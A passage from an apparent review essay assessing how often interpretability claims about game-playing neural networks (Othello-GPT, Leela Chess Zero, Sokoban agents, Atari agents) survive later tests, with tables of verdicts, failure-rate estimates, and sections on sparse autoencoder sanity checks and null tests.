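Li and colleagues presented their result as evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can build a "world model". Whether this is right depends on which of several things "world model" means. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), interpretability researchers have largely settled on a modest definition, an internal representation from which the hidden state of whatever produced the data can be reconstructed. In Othello that state is the board, so under this definition the world-model claim adds nothing to the first claim, and both held up when tested.

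*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) sets a much higher standard. It treats a game as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and counts a network as recovering the game only if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence. Othello-GPT comes close. In Garg's test, its top choice was legal in 99.94% of positions, but in only 98.67% of those after a player had to pass, because the list of moves does not show passes. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58.

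By the same standard, a sister network trained on championship games instead of random ones did much worse. As Cao and colleagues summarise the 2024 findings, this network may predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it goes on to produce invalid. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) relies on that work to describe Othello-GPT's world model as fragmented, but Cao and colleagues state that the finding does not apply to the network trained on random games, which is the one in which Nanda and colleagues and Garg found the linear board.

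A third meaning is that the network uses the board as its starting point when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on newly trained Othello networks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network further on a few examples, and looked at its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position. Their transformer, which has the same general design as Othello-GPT, scored 0.703 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An identical network without Othello training scored 0.708, so learning the game had not improved the score.

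Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and all the networks tended to treat such boards as more alike than other pairs. In one example, the researchers trained a network further to draw the board. It got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. This makes sense for a network originally trained only to predict legal moves.

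These results are not direct evidence against the original network, which was trained differently and seems to have been more accurate. Vafa and colleagues say in one passage that about 90% of top choices were legal, and in another that nearly 100% were. Their test also measures what a network learns from new examples, and a network might track the board when predicting moves without using that information to learn arbitrary labels.

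The world-model claim is best rated "narrowed". Othello-GPT has a usable record of the board, but the evidence does not show that it has a compact version of the rules or a representation that helps with other tasks. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as support for the view that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses his view and points out that the experiments support the claim that the network uses a representation of the board state for prediction, and that calling this representation a world model adds no evidence of understanding.

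### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Othello claims are about the current position, but Jenner and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that a chess network represents moves that nobody has played yet. They studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a very strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program that tries out moves and replies. They removed the search program, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. It may do this by recognising patterns in the current position, or it may have learned to look ahead.

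They looked for positions that probably couldn't be solved by recognizing patterns alone. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that had a single winning line, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept only those that Leela itself solved, which left about 22,500. They count both players' moves, so the "third move" is the player's own second move.

Their first line of evidence is the patching experiment. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move had an average effect of 1.88. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

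The second comes from the network's attention heads, each of which carries information between squares using its own set of weights. In one head in layer 12, a single weight controls how much information passes from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

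Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. If the third move is a rook move, for instance, the "rook heads" could help compute what the rook would attack from its new square. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving that square in the heads that matched the piece. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

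A probe trained to predict the third move from the network's activations was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The probe is the weakest of the three. Good chess players can often guess a puzzle's key square from its pattern, so a simple rule might also beat 15% by a wide margin. The researchers did not compare the probe with such a rule. The result for the single attention weight is much harder to explain another way, because a general disturbance to the network would not make one weight matter more than thousands of others. However, patching the square of the opponent's reply did not have a similarly large effect, even though a player who looks ahead has to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles.

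"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" makes a limited claim. It does not say that Leela looks ahead in every position, describe the full procedure, or test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

### More moves and different puzzles

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by where their three moves land. In one group, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures the piece, and the third move lands somewhere else. The attention head in layer 12 mattered more in this group than in the others. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

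In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the first two moves land on the same square, compared with 47% before they filtered the puzzles. Their original averages therefore mostly describe sacrifices, and the effects that the researchers found in the other puzzles were weaker.

Cruz also tested whether Leela considers moves further ahead. Patching the square of the fifth move had a clear effect in some groups of puzzles and almost none in others, so the claim that Leela considers this move needs narrowing to certain kinds of puzzle. The claim has held only weakly for the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth. A probe did better on Leela than on a random network, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz describes this as near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

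Cruz's last experiment used 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares that belonged to one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network keeps more than one line available, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open.

### Right answers that the network discards

The original study used only puzzles that Leela solved, so it could not show what happens to look-ahead when the network gets a puzzle wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined those failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they have since revised. They used the *logit lens*, which passes the activations after a given layer straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers. The result is the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

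They found many puzzles in which the right move appeared in a middle layer but not in the final output, and called these forgotten puzzles. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played.

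A middle layer might have picked the right move by luck or through a simple pattern, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three original tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect. Setting the single attention weight to zero again lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The patching and attention effects were somewhat smaller than in the original tests, partly because the network gave the right move a lower probability to begin with. The network did look ahead in these puzzles, but its last layers overrode the result.

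The moves the network chose instead suggest why. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one (no capture or check). Leela also has an output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the network's chosen move.

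Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers generally favour safe play. To test this, they took formulas from an older chess program that score features such as king safety, and calculated how much the moves favoured at each layer would change these scores. Later layers did favour safer moves. The researchers then tried *steering*, adding a fixed direction to the activations during play. At layer 13, they added a direction that reduces the weight the network puts on countering the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

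This is strong evidence that a preference for safe moves plays a part, especially since random directions had much less effect. But it doesn't show that steering only helps the network play answers that look-ahead had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network with the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed without steering, and failed 129 that it had solved. Steering seems to make the network play bold moves more often in general, and puzzles tend to reward such moves.

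The researchers also considered whether training had taught the network to play the safe moves. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of the search program, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its weight to the right move. Training on these positions would have taught the network the right answers, so the safe moves are the network's own mistake. It probably learned a habit that works in most games and applied it in positions where it fails.

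Jenner and colleagues' claim about look-ahead held. Two other groups got similar results on the same network, and one of them used puzzles that the network fails, which nobody had chosen to suit the claim. The stronger idea that look-ahead decides which move Leela plays in difficult tactical positions needs narrowing. For every three puzzles that the network solved, there was roughly one in which look-ahead pointed to the right move and the network played another. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would incorrectly predict the network's move in those puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one.

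### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. This makes the game a good test of planning.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues at DeepMind published *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, about an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error. Its network has a memory and runs several rounds of calculation before each move, but it has no built-in search program or model of the game. The agent solved new levels well, and it solved more of them when given extra rounds of calculation before its first move. The researchers argued that it behaves like a planner. But this evidence is only about behaviour, and a network that uses extra time to improve simple reactions could show the same benefit.

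In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues used linear probes on the activations of an agent of the same design. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box from there and in which direction, and together these predictions formed a route for each box. The routes became more accurate over the rounds of calculation, and when the researchers edited the activations to encode a different route, the agent tended to follow it. These results supplied the internal evidence that the 2019 study lacked.

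Taufeeque and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their own agent. They found that it sometimes walks in circles before it touches a box, mostly in hard levels, where the extra steps give it more rounds of calculation. This corrected the natural reading that the circling is a mistake. In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they traced part of the procedure in the network's weights. Certain groups of activations store the direction in which a box will move from each square, and the weights between them extend a route forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights contain information about how each move changes a box's position, so the network had learned part of a model of the game, although researchers call its training method "model-free".

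Sandmann and colleagues cite both groups' work as evidence that such circuits affect what a network does. The claim that these agents form plans and act on them held, but only for agents the two groups trained themselves. For DeepMind's original agent, the claim has gained support but has not been tested directly. Nobody appears to have repeated the forgotten-puzzle analysis in Sokoban, which would mean collecting levels the agent fails and checking whether its activations contained a correct plan at an earlier round.

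## What failure rate the record supports

Of the 30 tested claims in the table below, 17 held, eight needed narrowing and five failed. The failure rate is 17% if narrowed claims count as successes and 43% if they count as failures. Both rates cover only tested claims, and most claims in this field are untested.

### The verdicts in one table

The table includes a claim if somebody ran a test that could have counted against it. The fifth column shows whether the testers used the network that the claim was about. For example, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a Sokoban agent and tested their claim about it on that same agent, so the entry is yes.

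| Claim | Game and year | Original evidence | Test | Same network? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur maps reveal a planted cue | Three games, 2018 | Saliency | Greydanus and colleagues planted hint pixels | Yes | Held |
| Blur maps reflect what agents learned | Atari, 2018 | Saliency | Huber and colleagues randomised weights | No | Narrowed |
| Maps mark the pixels that matter most | Atari, 2021 | Saliency | Huber and colleagues uncovered top pixels first | No | Narrowed |
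| Agents overfit to their opponent | Pong, 2018 | Saliency | Several groups changed the opponent | No | Held for most agents |
| Agents aim at tunnels | Breakout, 2015 | Recordings, later saliency | Tosch and colleagues left one brick in a column | No | Narrowed |
| The agent depends on the score display | Amidar, 2019 | Saliency | Atrey and colleagues changed the score | Yes | Held |
| Nearby enemies are more salient | Amidar, 2019 | Saliency | Atrey and colleagues moved enemies | Yes | Failed (object maps) |
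| Agents play by following the ball | Pong, 2024 | Saliency | Delfosse and colleagues hid or froze the opponent | Yes | Failed |
| Some agents depend more on the bricks | Breakout, 2025 | Saliency | Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks | Yes | Held |
| Agents prefer the more salient ball | Pong, 2025 | Saliency | Beylier and colleagues made agents choose | Yes | Held |
| The agent mainly uses the bright areas | Four games, 2019 | Attention | Mott and colleagues removed low weights | Yes | Held |
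| The agent reacts to enemies in new places | Seaquest, 2019 | Attention | Mott and colleagues pasted in a fish | Yes | Held, one episode |
| Maps match human gaze better than chance | Atari, 2019 | Attention | Nikulin and colleagues used eye-tracking data | Yes | Narrowed |
| Features detect buzzsaws and enemies | CoinRun, 2020 | Mechanistic | Hilton and colleagues removed the features | Yes | Held |
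| The network has and uses a board state | Othello, 2022 | Mechanistic | Two groups edited the board state | Yes | Held |
| The board state is non-linear | Othello, 2022 | Mechanistic | Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs | Yes | Failed |
| The network has a world model | Othello, 2022 | Mechanistic | Several groups set stricter tests | Partly | Narrowed |
| The network uses many local rules | Othello, 2025 | Mechanistic | Singh and colleagues replaced neurons | Yes | Narrowed |
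| Leela represents its next-but-one move | Chess, 2024 | Mechanistic | Sandmann and colleagues used new puzzles | Yes | Held |
| Leela looks further ahead than that | Chess, 2025 | Mechanistic | Cruz patched later squares | Yes | Narrowed |
| Look-ahead decides Leela's move | Chess, 2024 | Mechanistic | Sandmann and colleagues studied its failures | Yes | Narrowed |
| Agents form plans and act on them | Sokoban, 2025 | Mechanistic | Bush and colleagues edited the plans | Yes | Held |
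| The agent memorised where to go | Ms. Pac-Man, 2018 | Other: decoded pictures | Atrey and colleagues' survey lists the test with an added pellet | Yes | Held |
| The agent is biased to shoot from the left | Space Invaders, 2018 | Other: recordings | Annasamy and Sycara inverted the aliens | Yes | Held |
| The agent has not learned to resurface | Seaquest, 2019 | Other: generated screens | Rupprecht and colleagues watched how it died | Yes | Held |
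| The agent nudges the table to score | Pinball, 2019 | Other: recordings | Anyone can count the nudges | Yes | Held |
| Agents understand the game in general | Amidar, 2018 | Other: high scores | Witty and colleagues altered situations | Yes | Failed |
| Skill depends on familiar situations | Amidar, 2018 | Other: behaviour | The same test | Yes | Held |
| The agent finds the ball by the other paddle | Pong, 2024 | Other: a readable rule | Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent | Yes | Held (decision tree) |
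| Agents have learned to go for the coin | CoinRun, 2022 | Other: high scores | Langosco and colleagues moved the coin | Yes | Failed |

Some of these rows could easily have been classified differently. The Amidar score claim counts as held because the agent played worse when the score display was wrong, although nobody has shown that the agent uses the score to navigate. The claim that look-ahead decides Leela's move is stronger than anything Jenner and colleagues published. Seven of the nine mechanistic rows concern just two networks, Othello-GPT and Leela.

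### How the count moves

| Original evidence | Held | Narrowed | Failed | Failure rate, narrowed as success | Failure rate, narrowed as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 5 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 50% |
| Attention | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| Mechanistic | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11% | 56% |
| Other | 6 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| All | 17 | 8 | 5 | 17% | 43% |

The mechanistic claims have nearly the lowest failure rate under one scoring method and the highest under the other. This is probably because researchers keep testing Othello-GPT and Leela on new positions, and each new set can reveal a condition that the first paper did not mention. Nobody seems to have retested the pinball agent, so the claim about it has had little chance to be scored as anything other than "held".

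Claims held less often when someone other than their authors tested them. Authors tested 21 of the 30 claims themselves, and 14 of those (two-thirds) held. Other researchers tested the remaining nine, of which three (one-third) held, five needed narrowing and one failed. With so few cases, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur by chance about one time in ten.

In four of the five failures, the people who refuted the claim had also put it into words, usually because it was what a casual observer would assume, such as that a Pong agent follows the ball or that a CoinRun agent seeks the coin. The fifth claim, that Othello-GPT represents the board state non-linearly, is the only one that researchers had published as a finding and others then overturned.

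### Bounds for the 46 surveyed claims

The table mixes claims from many sources, with no rule set in advance for which to include. The survey by Atrey and colleagues is better in this respect because they searched by a stated method and listed every claim they found. Three of the 46 claims came with an experiment, and all three held. The failure rate for all 46 could be anywhere from 0%, if the other 43 are all true, to 93% (43/46), if they are all false.

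These bounds are wide because they assume nothing about the untested claims. Settling one more claim would move one end of the range by about two percentage points, so testers would have to settle 20 more to shrink the range to 50 points. That is unlikely to happen soon, since Beylier and colleagues report that most studies of saliency in game agents either develop a new kind of saliency map or design an agent with one built in.

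Later experiments on other agents do not settle these claims either. The survey includes a 2015 explanation by Bogdanovic and colleagues that a Freeway agent ignores distant cars in favour of the more dangerous ones close by. In newer tests, some agents could no longer cross the road once the traffic had stopped, which makes this explanation less believable. But those tests used different agents, so the 2015 claim stays among the 43.

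### What three case studies can show

Atrey and colleagues' three case studies are sometimes read as three failures in three tests. Suppose that reading is right, and let f be the share of such claims that are false. A uniform prior treats every value of f between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any test. Three independent tests all end in failure with probability f³, so after the tests the probability density of f is 4f³, where the 4 makes the total probability equal 1. The mean is

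∫ f · 4f³ df = 4/5 = 80%

and the chance that f is below some value x is x⁴. The middle 95% of the distribution therefore runs from 0.025^(1/4) to 0.975^(1/4), or from 40% to 99%.

Even this wide interval is too narrow, because the tests were not independent. The same group ran all three on agents trained with one learning method and default settings, and two of the three tests concerned Amidar. If that method produces agents that memorise Amidar, both Amidar claims would be more likely to fail. In the extreme case, the three tests are only as informative as one, and a single failure gives a mean of 67% and an interval from 16% to 99%.

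Counting all three claims as failures is also harsh. In the table, the enemy claim failed, the tunnel claim needed narrowing and the score claim held. If the tunnel claim counts as a failure, two of the three claims failed, which gives a mean failure rate of 60% and an interval from 19% to 93%. If it counts as a success, one of the three failed, which gives a mean of 40% and an interval from 7% to 81%.

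### Correcting for which claims get tested

People may test a claim because it already looks doubtful. Suppose that a share p of all claims is false, and that testers pick a false claim k times as often as a true one. The share of false claims among the tested ones is then

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

If 80% of tested claims fail (q = 0.8) and false claims are three times as likely to be tested as true ones (k = 3), then the share of all claims that are false, p, is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. For example, if 57 of 100 claims are false, and testers check 30% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, they will test about 17 false claims and 4 true ones, so about 80% of the claims they test will fail.

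A selection effect can also run the other way, with k below 1. Researchers who test their own claims before publishing will tend to choose the ones they expect to pass. These are the rates that the formula gives for the two ways of scoring the table and for the harsh reading of the case studies:

| How much likelier a false claim is to be tested | Observed 17% | Observed 43% | Observed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
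| One-third as likely | 38% | 70% | 92% |
| Equally likely | 17% | 43% | 80% |
| Three times as likely | 6% | 20% | 57% |

Both kinds of selection are probably at work. Atrey and colleagues chose their hypotheses by noting behaviour that was "atypical, interesting or popular", which does not give a representative sample. On the other hand, researchers whose own explanations fail a test will often drop them without publishing the result. If half of all failed tests are unpublished, there were ten failures rather than the five in the table, and the rate rises from 5/30 to 10/35, or 29%.

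Vague claims can never be counted as failures. One of the 46 surveyed explanations, for example, is that an agent playing Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly passed enough cars. It is hard to say what the agent would have to do to show that it was not celebrating. Such claims don't explain anything either, so a low failure rate in a field full of them would not be reassuring.

### What a proper denominator looks like

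Nobody knows k for game-playing agents, and it can't be calculated from the formula. The usual way to avoid this problem is to choose claims by a rule unrelated to how believable they are, and then test them. Psychologists have done something close to this. *Reproducibility* (2025) summarises a project that set out to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals, and 36% of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction.

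The most ambitious project of this kind, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), began with 3,900 papers from 54 journals and chose 1,500 as eligible for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164, covering 274 claims. Of these claims, 151 replicated (55.1%, with a 95% interval from 49.2% to 60.9%). The project was part of a programme of 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

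The project tested only 11% of its eligible papers, not much more than the 7% of surveyed claims that came with an experiment. The bounds without assumptions about the untested papers are nearly as wide too. About 83 of the 164 tested papers did not replicate, so between 6% and 95% of the 1,500 might not. The random selection makes the narrow interval reasonable, because it gives some grounds for expecting the untested papers to resemble the tested ones. Those grounds are imperfect because teams took on studies they had the skills and resources to repeat. Psychology made up 24% of the original papers but 35% of the finished ones.

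Even with a good denominator, the rate depends on how one counts. The same project's success rate falls to 49.3% when counted by paper instead of by claim, because some papers contributed several claims. This choice also matters for the surveyed claims, 17 of which come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues. Across 13 definitions of a successful replication, the project's rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) concludes that there is no single answer to what it means for a result to have replicated. Deciding whether to score "narrowed" as a success or a failure raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

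The failure rate also depends on how strong the tests are. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) calculates that replication projects look more successful because they use larger samples than the original studies, which raises the expected replication rate in psychology and social science from 46% to 53%. The 2026 project had a median chance of 99.6% of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Hardly anyone who tests explanations of game agents calculates this chance, and some tests, such as the one with moved enemies in Amidar, could easily have missed a modest effect.

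None of these percentages can substitute for the missing failure rate in games. A replication tests whether the same result appears again, while most of the tests in the table check whether an explanation correctly predicts something new. An experiment can replicate even when its explanation is wrong, as happened with the non-linear board state in Othello-GPT.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a defined sample of mechanistic claims. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of neural networks and had language models compare the wording of each claim with the method behind it. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, for example when researchers call a set of components "the circuit" after showing only that changing them changes the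 output. The figure is rough, because the main annotation gave 53.5% but a rerun of the same language model with a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Their instructions to the annotators included a scale for whether each claim had replicated fully, partly or not at all, but they report no replication rate.

A similar project for game agents would need fewer than 865 researchers. Somebody could draw 15 of the 46 surveyed claims at random, write down a test for each before running any, and publish all the results. If eight of the 15 failed, the uniform-prior interval for the failure rate would run from about 30% to 75%. That is still wide, but the estimate would apply to a known set of claims.

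### Claims of weakness and claims of skill

Seven of the 30 claims in the table describe a weakness, such as memorising positions, overfitting to an opponent or depending on the score display, and all seven held. Another 14 describe something the agent does well, such as aiming, planning or keeping track of the board. Six of these held, four needed narrowing and four failed. The remaining nine are about the maps themselves or are hard to classify as a strength or a weakness.

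If claims in the two groups were equally likely to hold, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. But that calculation treats the claims as independent, and several come from the same experiments. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent in Pong, they refuted the claim that the agent follows the ball and supported the claim that it relies on the other paddle. The Amidar tests by Witty and colleagues also refuted one claim and supported another, and the evidence that Pong agents overfit comes largely from the same altered games. Without those three claims of weakness, all four that remain held, and the probability of such a split by chance rises to about 7%.

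The pattern is not surprising, since a skill is harder to confirm than a weakness. *The Quantification of Replicability* cites a similar result from a 2021 replication project, in which only 40% of 97 positive results replicated, while null results replicated considerably more often. A claim of weakness is a little like a null result, since both are findings that something is missing.

Researchers also seem to choose claims about weaknesses when they decide what to test. By a generous count, about a dozen of the 46 surveyed claims describe a weakness, including all three that came with an experiment. Three claims drawn at random would all describe weaknesses about once in 70 tries, although two of the three tested claims come from one paper and so were hardly separate choices.

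Claims of skill failed less often when they rest on evidence from inside the network. Of the seven such claims, four held, three needed narrowing and none failed. Of the other seven, which rest on maps, recordings or high scores, four failed. This difference may not show that looking inside a network is a better way to find real skills, because the four claims that failed are the same four that researchers had put into words in order to test them, while the seven from inside the network were mostly findings that their authors already believed.

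## Whether the rate applies to today's mechanistic claims

The rates in the previous section come from claims about game-playing agents, and most of those claims were not mechanistic. Most mechanistic claims published today are about language models. Applying the rates to one of these newer claims means assuming that it resembles the older claims in the ways that made some of them fail.

There are good reasons for this assumption. Researchers still often notice a pattern inside a network and then write the explanation, and Joshi and colleagues judged about half of such claims to be worded more strongly than the method supports. Much of the work also concerns only a few networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is the only one that all earlier circuit-finding methods support. Comparisons with random networks are still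 not routine. Several explanations can also fit the same network equally well, so a good fit does not show that an explanation is right.

The case against applying the rate is that mechanistic researchers test their claims by changing the network and predicting what it will do next. In Othello, chess and Sokoban, such edits changed the networks' moves as the claims predicted, and other groups repeated some of the results. Hardly any of the 46 claims in the 2020 survey had faced a test like that, so their failure rate may overstate how often claims that have faced one are wrong.

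### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It approximates a layer's activations, x, as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

There are many more directions d than neurons in the layer, but for any input nearly all the strengths z are zero. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. A direction together with its strength is called a *latent*. If a latent is active only on text about deadlines, for instance, researchers may conclude that the language model has learned a feature for deadlines.

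An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate each latent and then describe it. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to tell where the latent is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depend on what the language model has learned. They trained SAEs on models from Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For comparison with the trained models, they used three kinds of random model: one with all its weights randomised, one that kept only its learned word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words), and one from before its first step of training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise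 in place of each word. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest Pythia models than in the larger ones. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

The latents did differ between the random and trained models. In the random models, most responded to one word or a few. One responded to "trainers", for example, and another to "papers". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of those latents still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues originally called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title limits the claim to the metrics.

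Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, made the same distinction. One pointed out that a latent for a single word is the easiest kind to describe, which would explain the high scores. Another cited a similar control that the AI company Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The researchers also found many single-word latents there but could not make much sense of the others.

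Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In their "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction starts random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). This version scored 0.87 for its descriptions, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. It scored 0.69 on finding a given concept with a single latent, compared with 0.72 for the normal SAE, and 0.73 on editing one fact without disturbing others, compared with 0.72.

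These directions are less random than they sound, because the soft-frozen SAE still had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that point. In the 2,304 dimensions of the model Korznikov and colleagues used, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When they froze the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation in the activations that the SAE could reproduce fell from 0.85 to 0.58. But the fully frozen SAE could still match a normal SAE at finding concepts. In one setting, both scored 0.70.

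They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations well even when most of its directions don't match the true features.

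Some of the benchmarks are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six of them and found that two should not be used at all, partly because their scores fell as an SAE received more training. Chanin also reran each benchmark on the same SAE with different random seeds. On the benchmark for finding a concept with a single latent, two single-run scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues report a gap of only 0.03 on a test of this type, so the test may be too noisy to tell a good SAE from a mediocre one.

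The claim that these scores show learned features has failed. Claims about particular features that rest only on such scores are therefore untested again.

### Null tests

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. In the results, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance.

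*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes a null test, which works for any method that gives a score:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
2. Apply it in the same way to B networks that have the same design but random weights.
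3. Count how many of the random networks score at least as high, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = 5/101, or about 0.05. With only 20 random networks, p falls just below 0.05 if none matches it.

The paper applies the test to three claims based on probes, comparing each with results from 100 random networks. In the first, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In the second, probes predicted each word's part of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers passed the test.

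The third claim was that a small Pythia model represents where places are on the globe. A probe on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the gap between the trained and random networks was far too large to be due to chance. The claim passed the test, but most of the information the probe reads was already in the embeddings.

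What a null test measures depends on which parts of the network are randomised. The Pythia test kept the learned embeddings and randomised the other layers, so it measured what those layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned anything about geography. A null test can't choose between two explanations of the same trained network, since both may fit it far better than they fit a random one.

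### Several explanations for one network

An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out every rival. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of one that isn't. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the network's output for both inputs, and may conclude that A is the mechanism. Another researcher who switches off A can conclude the same about B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple.

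An intervention can settle which explanation is right. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation that only B matters predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the explanation that only A matters. Only the explanation that includes both units fits both results. This supports the case for mechanistic methods, but the researcher has to know which intervention to try.

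In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps produce XOR, including "either input is 1, but not both" and "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the other way round".

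Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute the right answer when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. Each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their steps. To count as a match, the neurons had to respond correctly when the researchers swapped in values from another input. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even interventions did not single out one algorithm.

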